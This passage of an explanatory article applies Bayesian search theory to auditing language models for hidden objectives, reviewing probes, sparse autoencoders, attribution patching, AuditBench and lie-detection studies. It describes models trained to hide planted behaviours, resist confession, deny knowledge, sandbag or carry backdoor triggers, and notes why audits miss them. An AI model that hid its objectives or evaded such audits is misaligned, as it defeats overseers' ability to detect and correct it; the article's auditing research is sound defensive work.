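| 99 to 1 | 7 | 13 |
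| 999 to 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 999,999 to 1 | 20 | 1,413 |

With a known detection rate of one half, each failed look in a location halves the odds that the target is there, so even an extremely confident prior delays the search by only 20 looks. With a uniform prior on the rate, later failures are weak evidence, because the searcher begins to suspect that the method is poor rather than that the location is wrong. The delay then grows roughly with the square root of the odds. Hong assumes throughout that the detection function is correct, either from physical laws or from repeated testing. A searcher who has a doubtful prior and no such measurements should avoid extreme priors, and has more to gain from testing the method on planted targets, since a failed look is stronger evidence when the method reliably finds them.

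## Where would the three numbers come from in a neural network?

To apply the rule, an auditor looking for a hidden objective needs a prior, a detection probability and a cost for each place in the network. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 give rough values for all three, but the detection probabilities come almost entirely from models in which researchers planted the target.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a long list of numbers for each token and adds its own result to the list. A component is a smaller part of a layer, such as a neuron or an attention head (which moves information from one token to another). An activation is the number or list of numbers that a layer or component produces for a particular input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as whether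 the model is lying, from a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of the dictionary's entries match recognisable concepts.

### Cells, looks and detections in an audit

The cells could be the model's layers or its components. A large model has dozens of layers and millions of components. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in several of the experiments below, has 80 layers.

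An objective isn't confined to one layer, because each layer adds to what earlier layers produced, and information that appears at one depth can stay readable for many layers afterwards. To keep the search problem well defined, the auditor can define the target's location as the layer where a given tool detects it most clearly. The prior then depends on the tool as well as the network.

A look is one use of a tool at one layer, plus the work of interpreting the output. The auditor might train a probe there, list the dictionary entries that are active on a set of prompts, or give such readings to an AI agent to investigate. The search continues until someone correctly states the objective, so a suggestive output alone does not count as a detection. The classic problem has no false alarms, but these tools produce them, so the auditor has to check each suspicion against the model's behaviour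 and include that time in the cost of a look.

### Estimating which components matter

Researchers can test whether a component matters by activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, one that produces a behaviour and one that doesn't, then replace the component's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second and measure how much the output changes. Each component needs a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a model with 70 billion parameters on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so testing them all is infeasible.

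Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the same effect with calculus:

estimated effect = (activation on the second prompt - activation on the first) × gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation would move from 0.2 to 0.7 and the output rises by 3 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Two forward passes through the network and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once.

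The estimate treats a curve as a straight line, and Kramár and colleagues found two common ways this makes it miss important components. An attention weight can be on a flat part of its curve, where the gradient is almost zero even though a large change would have a large effect. A component can also affect the output both directly and through later layers, and if these effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them makes the total look negligible. Their improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly. It also repeats the estimate with the gradient through one layer removed at a time, which requires one more backward pass per layer, and averages the sizes of the results.

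Kramár and colleagues then actually patch the components, in decreasing order of the estimate. This is much like the rule when every look costs the same and never misses. Overestimating a component's effect wastes only one run, but if the estimate is too low, they may never patch that component. To limit that risk, they patch random subsets of the components they haven't patched individually. For each of these components, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't, and use a statistical test to put an upper limit on any effect they have missed. An auditor can use the limit to decide how much prior probability to leave on these components.

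If the cells are whole layers, the auditor can skip the estimate and patch each layer directly. With 80 layers, this takes 80 runs per pair of prompts, which requires little compute if the prompts are short. Attribution patching may also be less accurate for whole layers, because replacing a layer's entire output is a bigger change than replacing one neuron's.

Later methods have improved on AtP*. *RelP* (2025) still uses two forward passes and one backward pass, but it replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit for an output back through a network. Its rankings agree better with activation patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of attribution patching's error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than to the curve at the component itself. Correcting for that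 curve alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

Their remedy is to calculate the next term in the expansion. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, that term is ½ δᵀHδ. The reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the first estimate. In the example, if the second term were -1.2, the score would be 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, and the corrected effect would be only 0.3. The researcher screens every component with attribution patching and corrects only those with a high score. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that applies the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

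*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the order of the components directly. It gives every component an adjustable score. At each training step it draws a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components alone, and mixes values from a second prompt into the others. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour. The method has the highest average score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how much of a behaviour the top-ranked components preserve. It scores 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

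The same method can rank the weights changed by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Arora and colleagues removed the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while leaving its other abilities intact, by restoring 1% of its weights to their values before fine-tuning. An auditor with a copy of the model from before a suspect stage of training could use such a ranking to see which layers hold the changes behind a behaviour.

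All these methods need a behaviour to trace, so the researcher must have a prompt that produces it or a judge that recognises it. An auditor who doesn't yet know the objective has neither. Attribution can refine the prior only after the model has done something odd. The scores also measure effect sizes rather than probabilities. To turn them into priors, the auditor would have to check, on models with known objectives, how often the target was in the highest-scoring cells.

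### Does the best layer carry over?

Before a model has shown any odd behaviour, the auditor's best evidence for a prior is where probes and other readers have worked in earlier models. They have tended to work best in the middle of the network, but the best place varies.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tests lie detectors at 16 depths in four models, from about a quarter of the way through the network to the last layer. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the hardest set of lies, the model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests have shown that it does. A published probe at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.12 on these lies, so it usually rates the honest answers as more deceptive. A probe trained the same way at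 the middle layer does well.

That doesn't prove that the middle layer reveals the lie itself. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all used the same sentence. They tested directions made by subtracting a model's average activation when it plays honest characters from its average when it plays deceptive ones. In this comparison, their three main directions at the middle layer did no better than random ones on Llama and Qwen.

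A different direction separated the identical sentences in some models. Al Zami and colleagues built it by putting the same denial after questions that the model can answer and after questions that nobody can answer, then taking the difference in activations. It worked on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. Across all kinds of lie, the best of the role-play directions beat probes trained on a single set of lies in three models and failed in Qwen. The best layer and tool for one model are therefore a reasonable first guess for another, but the guess will sometimes be wrong.

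The choice of layer can also matter much less than the choice of tool. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, training facts, tokens and pair of honest and dishonest instructions. The layer explained 2.7% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the pair of instructions explained 70.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 5.8% and 71.0%. For Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, roughly from the middle to three quarters of the way through the model. The result suggests that layers in this range are nearly interchangeable for these probes, but it doesn't cover the early layers, where Al Zami and colleagues saw the probe fail.

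For other targets, the depth of the reader matters more. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They applied this method to a model deliberately trained to exploit the flaws of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Descriptions from a reader just before the midpoint of the network named this objective. Descriptions from a reader two thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits, but not the objective that explained them.

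Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier layer because previous work on the same kind of model had located the concept there. Their readers for three other models were all two thirds of the way through, so an auditor who copied that setting would have looked in the wrong cell. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) probed every layer of 16 models for a distinction between harmful and safe statements, and also report that the results depend on both the layer and the type of model.

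The preference for middle layers partly reflects where people have looked. In several of the experiments below, the researchers read only one layer, chosen in advance, which was usually the middle one or one shortly after it. Success in these experiments is evidence that the middle layers work, but it is little evidence about the others.

An auditor could build a fairer prior by running one tool at every depth on a set of planted models. Suppose the auditor divides the network into four bands, and over ten models the tool worked best once in the first band, six times in the second, three times in the third and never in the fourth. Adding one to each count, so that the fourth band doesn't get a prior of zero, and dividing by the new total of 14 gives priors of 0.14, 0.50, 0.29 and 0.07.

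### How often do audits find a planted target?

The largest set of measurements comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as having it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The 14 behaviours and four training recipes make 56 models.

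An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name up to ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if one of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated every audit 16 times, so each figure below is based on up to 896 audits.

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
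|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated test suite, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. The helper is a second model that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and runs them all. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer while the model writes.

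These rates include successes that chat alone would also achieve, so they overstate what a tool adds after an auditor has tried chatting. If the best tool succeeds in every audit where chat does, it also succeeds in (58.0 - 35.5) / (100 - 35.5), or about 35%, of the audits where chat fails. That is the detection probability to use for a look that follows a failed conversation.

Five of the tools read or change activations, always at layer 40 or 50. On the easiest models, which were planted with documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into likely next words, gave little benefit for any of the four recipes.

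The detection probability depends on the target as well as the tool. Averaged over tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest of the four recipes and 22.2% of the time on the hardest. The agent with only chat found concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and deference to users in 17. With Petri's summaries, it found them in 37 and 41. An auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of target a model contains, and so doesn't know the detection probability even for a tool researchers have tested thousands of times.

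When the detection rate is unknown, a failed look lowers the value of a second one. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours planted with documents under one kind of training against confession and 82.6% under the other. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies that it found about 31% of those planted with conversations. If the two ways of planting are equally likely and the first audit fails, a second has about a 41% chance of success, compared with 58% for the first.

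### What a tool shows and what the auditor concludes

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by asking a judge whether their output contained evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits, which they call a tool-to-agent gap.

Some agents hardly used the tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues also report, in a summary of the work, that agents often called a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. Other agents followed false leads. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them.

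Clear evidence could also fail to lead the agents to the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The detection probability of a look is therefore the chance that the tool shows the evidence times the chance that the auditor then draws the right conclusion from it. If the tool shows the evidence 80% of the time and the auditor understands it 40% of the time, the detection probability is 0.32. Repeating the reading would help this auditor little, since most failures happen after the evidence has appeared. Giving the same output to a better investigator would help more and require no extra computation on the network.

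Probes have a similar problem. A probe can have a high ranking score and still miss most lies, because the auditor must set a threshold that doesn't flag too many honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in each data set. None of the six detectors they checked this way caught half of the lies on any model, and the best caught 47%. The index should use the share of lies caught at a threshold that flags a tolerable number of honest answers.

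### Human teams and the 2025 blind game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game with human teams. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model in a later version of the experiment was trained. Its training data included invented documents about an academic paper that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

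Four teams used auditing tools to investigate the model without knowing its objective, and three found the objective. This gives an estimated detection probability of 0.75, but the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only four results. If every value was equally likely beforehand, the central 90% credible interval is 0.34 to 0.92. The estimate also applies to a team's whole investigation, not to a look at one layer. Researchers can't measure how a team would do on a second attempt, because by then the team knows the answer.

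Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which made the game repeatable. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, and failed with one trained without the invented documents. So a look at the same layer can have a very different detection probability depending on the autoencoder's training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both a reader and a sparse autoencoder on general data only. Agents with the reader could find the root cause without access to the model's training data, while the autoencoder didn't reliably help. In a typical success, the agent first got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then applied the reader to the answer and found a description of the habit as a known bias of reward models. When agents could search the early training data, a search for "reward model"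 often turned up the invented documents almost at once, and the reader added nothing. The look that takes the least effort in an audit may therefore be outside the network.

### What a look costs

The costs of reading a network range from almost nothing to weeks of computation. The figures below come from the papers already described.

| Step | Published cost | When the auditor pays |
|---|---|---|
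| Attribution patching | two forward passes and one backward pass | once per pair of prompts, for all components |
| Second-order correction | about three times a backward pass | for each component flagged |
| Integrated gradients, which average the gradient over many steps, in models of 8 billion parameters or more | about 25 GPU-days | for each task |
| Trained linear probe | one weighted sum per answer | at each look |
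| Training an activation reader for Gemma 3 27B | 1.5 days on 16 GPUs | once per layer |
| Audit by an agent | 25,000 tokens, plus the tools | at each look |

Training the reader takes 24 GPU-days, not counting a preliminary stage that prepares the two copies of the model. This is a set-up cost, like moving the wardrobe. Each sparse autoencoder reads only one layer, so training readers for 20 layers at the same rate would take 480 GPU-days. An auditor therefore has a strong reason to make full use of one layer's reader before training another.

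Using a reader also takes compute. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so reading a transcript of 10,000 tokens produces 5 million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read longer transcripts in full, so they read selected parts. They also found that readers seem to transfer well between versions of a model with different fine-tuning, though they didn't study this carefully. If so, several audits can use the same reader, which spreads out the compute needed to train it.

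Published tools reduce the work of searching some cells. Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing sparse autoencoder for layer 50, so they did not have to train one. Another auditor of the same model could also use it, but would have to train a new one to search a layer without a published autoencoder. The auditor might reasonably start at layer 50 even if the prior were somewhat higher elsewhere.

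Measuring a detection probability also takes compute or staff time. In the AuditBench experiments, measuring one tool configuration took 896 audits of 25,000 tokens each, or about 22 million tokens, not counting the tools' own output. Tests without an agent take much less compute, and Sheshadri and colleagues used them to develop their tools, but they measure only whether evidence appears. Human teams take staff time, and each person can take part in a given game only once. To compare looks, the auditor has to convert GPU time, tokens and working hours into one unit, such as money.

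### How well do planted targets stand in for real ones?

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to suspect that planted objectives are easier to find than real ones. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, including false facts, risky financial advice and a word-guessing game.

Minder and colleagues took 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens of each, before and after fine-tuning. The average difference revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, although the web text was unrelated to it. When they translated the differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant. When they added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cakes as it wrote, the model answered a request for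 a joke about a barista with baking instructions.

An AI agent that had these readings and could ask the models five questions identified the broad topic for 91% of them. The best agent with only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the readings earned a high grade for details on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat agent.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent one theme all the time because every training example shares it. They tested this by replacing the relevant part of the activations with its value from before fine-tuning. The models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three also predicted ordinary text better.

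Adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the trace. One sample of ordinary text for every ten of fine-tuning data made a large difference, and with equal amounts, no agent reliably identified more than the broad topic. In one small model, the mixture also weakened the planted facts, so hiding the trace can weaken the target too. Fine-tuning on varied conversations, as developers do to make a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

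A real hidden objective would probably come from broad training like this, so the 91% is a poor guide to finding one. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the objective appeared, which an outside auditor may not have.

Planted lies can also be misleading because the model may not hold the belief it is supposed to be denying. Al Zami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues, which showed that this is often true of models trained to lie. When Cooney and colleagues built new models whose beliefs they had verified, detectors that read activations did much worse, while a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well. A detector can therefore score highly on a planted lie that isn't really a lie.

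Planted targets may also be harder than real ones in some respects. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confession, and the stronger method cut the rate of confessions to 1% or 2%. A model that acquired a real objective by accident might have had no such training. Since nobody knows which training method produces models closest to a real case, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on several kinds of planted model.

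How much an unsuccessful audit should reassure anyone depends heavily on which planted models were used to estimate the audit's success rate. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is 50% likely to have a hidden objective, and five independent audits find nothing. If each audit has the average success rate for the easiest models in AuditBench, 51.3%, the probability falls to about 3%. At the rate for the hardest models, 22.2%, it falls only to 22%.

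## How would the rule schedule a model audit, and where would it mislead?

In the example below, an auditor believes that a language model has a hidden objective and divides the network into three cells. A fourth cell stands for objectives that the auditor's tools cannot find. The numbers are invented, and a unit of cost might be an hour of work, including computation.

| Cell | Prior, p | Detection probability, q | Cost |
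|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 1 per look |
| Layer 40 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 4 to set up, then 1 per look |
| Late attention heads | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1 per look |
| Out of reach | 0.20 | 0 | none |

Layer 20 starts with an index of 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 and the heads start at 0.09. Each failed look multiplies the index by 0.7 for layer 20 and by 0.4 for the heads. Layer 40 needs the look-ahead index because it has a set-up cost, which could be the cost of training a sparse autoencoder there. Its ratio of detection probability to cost is 0.15/5 = 0.03 for one look, 0.225/6 = 0.0375 for two, 0.2625/7 = 0.0375 for three, and about 0.035 for four. The index is the largest of these ratios, 0.0375.

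| Looks | Cell | Index | Total cost | Chance of having found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | layer 20 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.105 |
| 2 | heads | 0.090 | 2 | 0.195 |
| 3 | layer 20 | 0.074 | 3 | 0.269 |
| 4 | layer 20 | 0.051 | 4 | 0.320 |
| 5 to 7 | layer 40 | 0.0375 | 11 | 0.582 |
| 8 | layer 20 | 0.036 | 12 | 0.618 |
| 9 | heads | 0.036 | 13 | 0.654 |

An auditor who considered only the next look would give layer 40 an index of 0.03 and postpone it until after looks 8 and 9. This mistake adds only about 0.02 units to the expected cost.

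### What nine failed looks mean

The auditor has a 0.654 probability of finding the objective within 13 units. If all nine looks fail, the posteriors are 0.58 for out of reach of these tools, 0.24 for layer 20, 0.11 for layer 40 and 0.07 for the heads. However many more looks the auditor then takes, the probability of finding the objective is at most 0.42.

The next look on the list is a fifth one at layer 20, which would succeed with probability 0.073. It is worth making only if finding the objective is worth more than about 14 units. Suppose the auditor could instead search the training data, at a cost of 3 units, and that this search finds 40% of the objectives that the other tools cannot reach. Its index is 0.2 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.027, which is below the 0.036 of the ninth look and above the 0.025 of the next look at layer 20, so the auditor should search the data right after the ninth look.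 The data search should come earlier if it can also find some of the objectives in the other cells.

The priors above assume that a hidden objective exists. If the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that none exists, every index halves and the order stays the same. Nine failed looks then lower the probability of a hidden objective from 50% to 26%. Further looks with the same tools can never lower it below 17%, because a tenth of the initial probability was on objectives that those tools can't detect. An auditor who has to bring the probability below 10% needs another method.

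### How the set-up cost moves the order

Changing only the set-up cost at layer 40 gives these plans:

| Set-up cost | Order of looks | Units spent before turning to layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 20, heads, 40, 20, 20, 40, 20, heads | 0 |
| 2 | 20, heads, 20, 40, 40, 20, 40, 20, heads | 3 |
| 4 | 20, heads, 20, 20, 40, 40, 40, 20, heads | 4 |
| 8 | 20, heads, 20, 20, 20, heads, 20, 40, 40, 40 | 7 |

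Layer 40 comes first only if the set-up costs less than 0.43 units, for instance because someone has already published an autoencoder for that layer. Set-up costs have affected real audits too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. It didn't use sparse autoencoders because training them for each model would have taken too much time and effort. The researchers later disagreed about how useful the autoencoders would have been, so it isn't clear whether the team was right to skip them.

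The order is just as sensitive to the detection probabilities. If a look at layer 20 succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, that layer's index starts at 0.035 and it drops from first place to sixth. The plan becomes heads, layer 40 three times, heads again, then layer 20.

### Running the same probe again

The schedule includes four looks at layer 20 and treats their misses as independent. But a linear probe is a fixed calculation, so running it again on the same activations gives the same answer and cannot find anything new.

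If the auditor repeated identical readings in every cell, only the first look at each would count, and the chance of success after 13 units would be 0.345 instead of 0.654. After a failed search, the auditor would put the probability that the objective was out of reach at 0.58, when the correct figure was 0.31, and would give up on the tools too early. Layer 20 would still be the most likely place, at 0.37.

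Randomness in the tool doesn't solve this. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Each inspected model had learned a secret word that it hinted at but never wrote. Depending on the oracle, a single answer named the word 22% to 43% of the time. If twenty sampled answers about the same activations were independent, the chance that all twenty missed the word would be less than 1%. In fact, all twenty missed it in 44% to 64% of cases.

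Such a tool is best described as sometimes unable to detect the target at all. For the oracle with the 44% figure, a rough model is that the question never works in 44% of cases and works 74% of the time in the rest. A second answer then adds 0.11 to the chance of success, compared with 0.24 if answers were independent.

A second look should therefore change something that might have made the first one miss, such as the prompts, the layer, the question or the tool. Torrielli and colleagues also had the oracles score a list of twenty candidate words. When all twenty free answers had missed, this scoring found the secret word 23% to 30% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess. An auditor rarely has a list of candidates, but other changes may help. The oracle tool in AuditBench runs the same question five times at each token position, over 50 different prompts, and the variety of prompts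 probably adds more than the repetition.

Auditors can measure the dependence between looks by running a method twice on planted targets and recording how often the second look succeeds after the first fails. That rate replaces q for the second look, and the index for looks that are not all alike then gives the order. The planted targets should vary in difficulty, because the oracles' accuracy varied about tenfold between secret words.

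### An objective that is in no single layer

The rule assumes that the target is in exactly one cell. A network may instead hold several copies of the same information, or divide a mechanism into parts that work only together, and these two cases need different remedies.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example of information copied across layers. Its detector combines features from several layers to tell whether a model is answering from memory or from a document it has been given. Removing any one layer's feature lowered the detector's score by at most 0.006, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If an objective is copied across layers like this, looking at any of them can find it. But a failed look at one layer is then evidence against its neighbours too, whereas Bayes' theorem raises their probabilities if the layers are treated as separate cells. An auditor who ignores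 this will work through a band of similar layers, expecting each to be more promising than the last. It is better to treat the band as one cell.

Copies also matter when the auditor checks a finding by removing what was found. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction linked to an unwanted behaviour from the activations at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can rebuild a direction removed from only one layer. Some cases of the behaviour still remained.

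The parts of a model that produce a behavior are harder to find. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence with the right person's name. They replaced the activations of a set of heads with those from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed to match. No single head or pair was enough, but a set of three was. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training, were equally good at the task and needed just two heads.

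An auditor who tested heads one at a time in this way would have a detection probability of zero in every cell, so the rule would give no order. Testing groups solves that problem but greatly increases the number of cells, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. He and colleagues kept the 14 most influential heads and tested all 16,384 subsets of those. An auditor could do the same with a ranking from attribution patching, but might leave out a head that matters only in combination with others.

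Another option is to define cells by function. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study backdoors that made models switch language when a hidden trigger appeared. Features played three roles: recognising the trigger, carrying the information forward and producing the chosen behaviour. The findings suggest that these roles carry over between models better than the features' layers or positions do. A prior over roles may therefore transfer better than a prior over layer numbers, though the evidence comes mainly from two models and a harmless behaviour.

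### When one look covers many layers

The auditor can record the activations of every model layer in a single forward pass, so a tool that reads many layers together searches several cells with one look.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes that read six layers at once, spaced from 30% to 90% of the way through the network. They used 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model made a statement it should have known was false. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Earlier probes had failed in the same setting, so the larger data set and the wider spread of layers seem to have helped, although the test doesn't separate their effects.

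In the invented schedule, suppose a joint probe has detection probability 0.4 in each of the three cells that the tools can reach. Those cells have a total probability of 0.8, so the probe succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If it costs 3 units, its ratio is 0.107, slightly higher than layer 20's, so it should come first.

Such a probe may change the search cells from layers to candidate goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe tests whether a particular denial is a lie, so the auditor must already have a goal to ask about, and each question is a look at one goal. The rule applies as before, with a prior for each goal, but an objective that the auditor hasn't thought of belongs in the out-of-reach cell.

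### Min-sum set cover

When looks overlap, finding the best order is a problem called min-sum set cover. In its simplest form, the target is equally likely to be in any of several places, and all looks have the same cost. Each look covers a known group of places and always finds the target if it is in one of them. The aim is to order the looks to minimize the average number needed to find the target.

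Torrielli and colleagues tested at which of three depths their oracles could read the secret word in four models. The depth three quarters of the way through worked for three models, the halfway depth for two of those three, and the depth a quarter of the way through only for the fourth model. If a new model is equally likely to resemble any of the four, the auditor should read at three quarters first and then at one quarter. An auditor who treated the depths as separate cells would read the halfway depth second, because it worked for two models and the quarter depth for only one. That second reading would be wasted, because the halfway depth works only in models where the first reading would already have succeeded.

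The greedy rule for this problem is to always choose the look that covers the most uncovered places. *Approximating Min-sum Set Cover* (Feige, Lovász and Tetali, 2002) proves that the average number of looks this rule takes to cover a place is at most four times the lowest possible, and that guaranteeing any factor below four is NP-hard. The paper credits the greedy result to earlier work by Bar-Noy and others on a related problem, and gives a simpler proof.

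The proof compares two bar charts, each with one bar per place. Let R be the number of places still uncovered just before a greedy look, and let X be the number of those places that the look covers. All R places wait for this look, so the greedy plan's total waiting time is the sum of R over all its looks. In the greedy chart, each R is divided equally among the X newly covered places, which gives each a bar of height R/X, so the chart's area is the greedy total. In the chart for the best plan, each bar's height is the number of looks the plan needs to reach that place, and the bars are in order of increasing height. The area of this chart is the best plan's total waiting time.

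Suppose the greedy chart is shrunk to half its width and half its height and placed against the right-hand edge of the best plan's chart. A point from a bar of height R/X is now at most R/(2X) high and at most R/2 from that edge. No look can cover more than X of the R places, or the greedy searcher would have chosen it, so the best plan can cover at most half of them in R/(2X) looks. At least R/2 places are then still uncovered, and their bars in the best plan's chart are tall enough to contain the point. The shrunken chart therefore fits inside the other, so the greedy total is at most four times the best total.

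The loss is often much smaller than the worst case. Feige and colleagues give an example that amounts to eleven equally likely places. One wide look covers places 1 to 4. Four other looks each cover a pair of places, 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8. Places 9, 10 and 11 need a look each. The greedy searcher starts with the wide look and then needs seven more to cover the remaining places, so finding the target takes 3.55 looks on average. Starting with the four paired looks makes the wide look unnecessary and reduces the average to 3.45.

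Looks in an audit have different costs and can miss. *A Local Search Algorithm for the Min-Sum Submodular Cover Problem* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Witter, 2022) describes a more general version in which each look has its own cost and adds less benefit as the searcher makes other looks. The greedy searcher chooses the largest gain per unit of cost, which is the original rule applied to overlapping looks, and the factor of 4 still holds. *Multi-Agent Discrete Search with Limited Visibility* (Ding and Castañón, 2017) proves that the chance of having found the target has these shrinking gains even when looks can miss, provided that the misses are independent.

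Hellerstein and colleagues also studied improving an order by repeatedly moving one look to a better position. In the example with eleven places, moving the wide look from first to last gives the best plan in one step. In their experiments on small data sets, this method could find better orders than the greedy rule. An auditor with a few dozen possible looks could easily run it on a computer.

Several variants fit particular audits:

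- If one forward pass serves many layers, their shared cost works like the panel that hid two cells, and the group with the best joint ratio should come first. *On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling* (2016) proves this for a broad class of shared costs and gives a method that costs at most twice the lowest possible.
- If the auditor has to find several parts before recognising the objective, the problem is the generalised version in *Improved Approximations for Min Sum Vertex Cover* (2020), where a target counts as found only after a required number of its places have been covered. The best guarantee is a factor of 4.509, from *A 4.509-Approximation Algorithm for Generalized Min Sum Set Cover* (2026). The same paper lowers the factor to 2 when the searcher needs every part.
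- If each tool has its own budget and works only at certain layers, Ding and Castañón's algorithm finds the allocation with the best chance of success, as long as the detection probability depends only on the layer. If it also depends on the tool, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy allocation has at least half the best possible chance.

### What auditors do instead

No published audit for a hidden objective appears to have used the rule to schedule its looks. The closest uses are in neighbouring fields. Iwayemi and Suthaharan (2024), in *Detecting decision-makers of an AI system in the feature maps under uncertainty*, used Bayesian search theory to calculate which of an image classifier's feature maps supported a decision when the picture was noisy, but they did not schedule an audit.

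*NanoZK* (2026) is closer to the rule. It lets a user check, layer by layer, that a provider ran the promised model. When the budget doesn't cover every layer, it scores the layers by how sensitive the model is to changes in them and checks the highest-scoring ones first. With enough budget for half the layers, this covered 9.6 percentage points more of the total sensitivity than choosing layers at random, on average over three models. If all checks cost the same and never miss, this is the rule with sensitivity in place of the prior.

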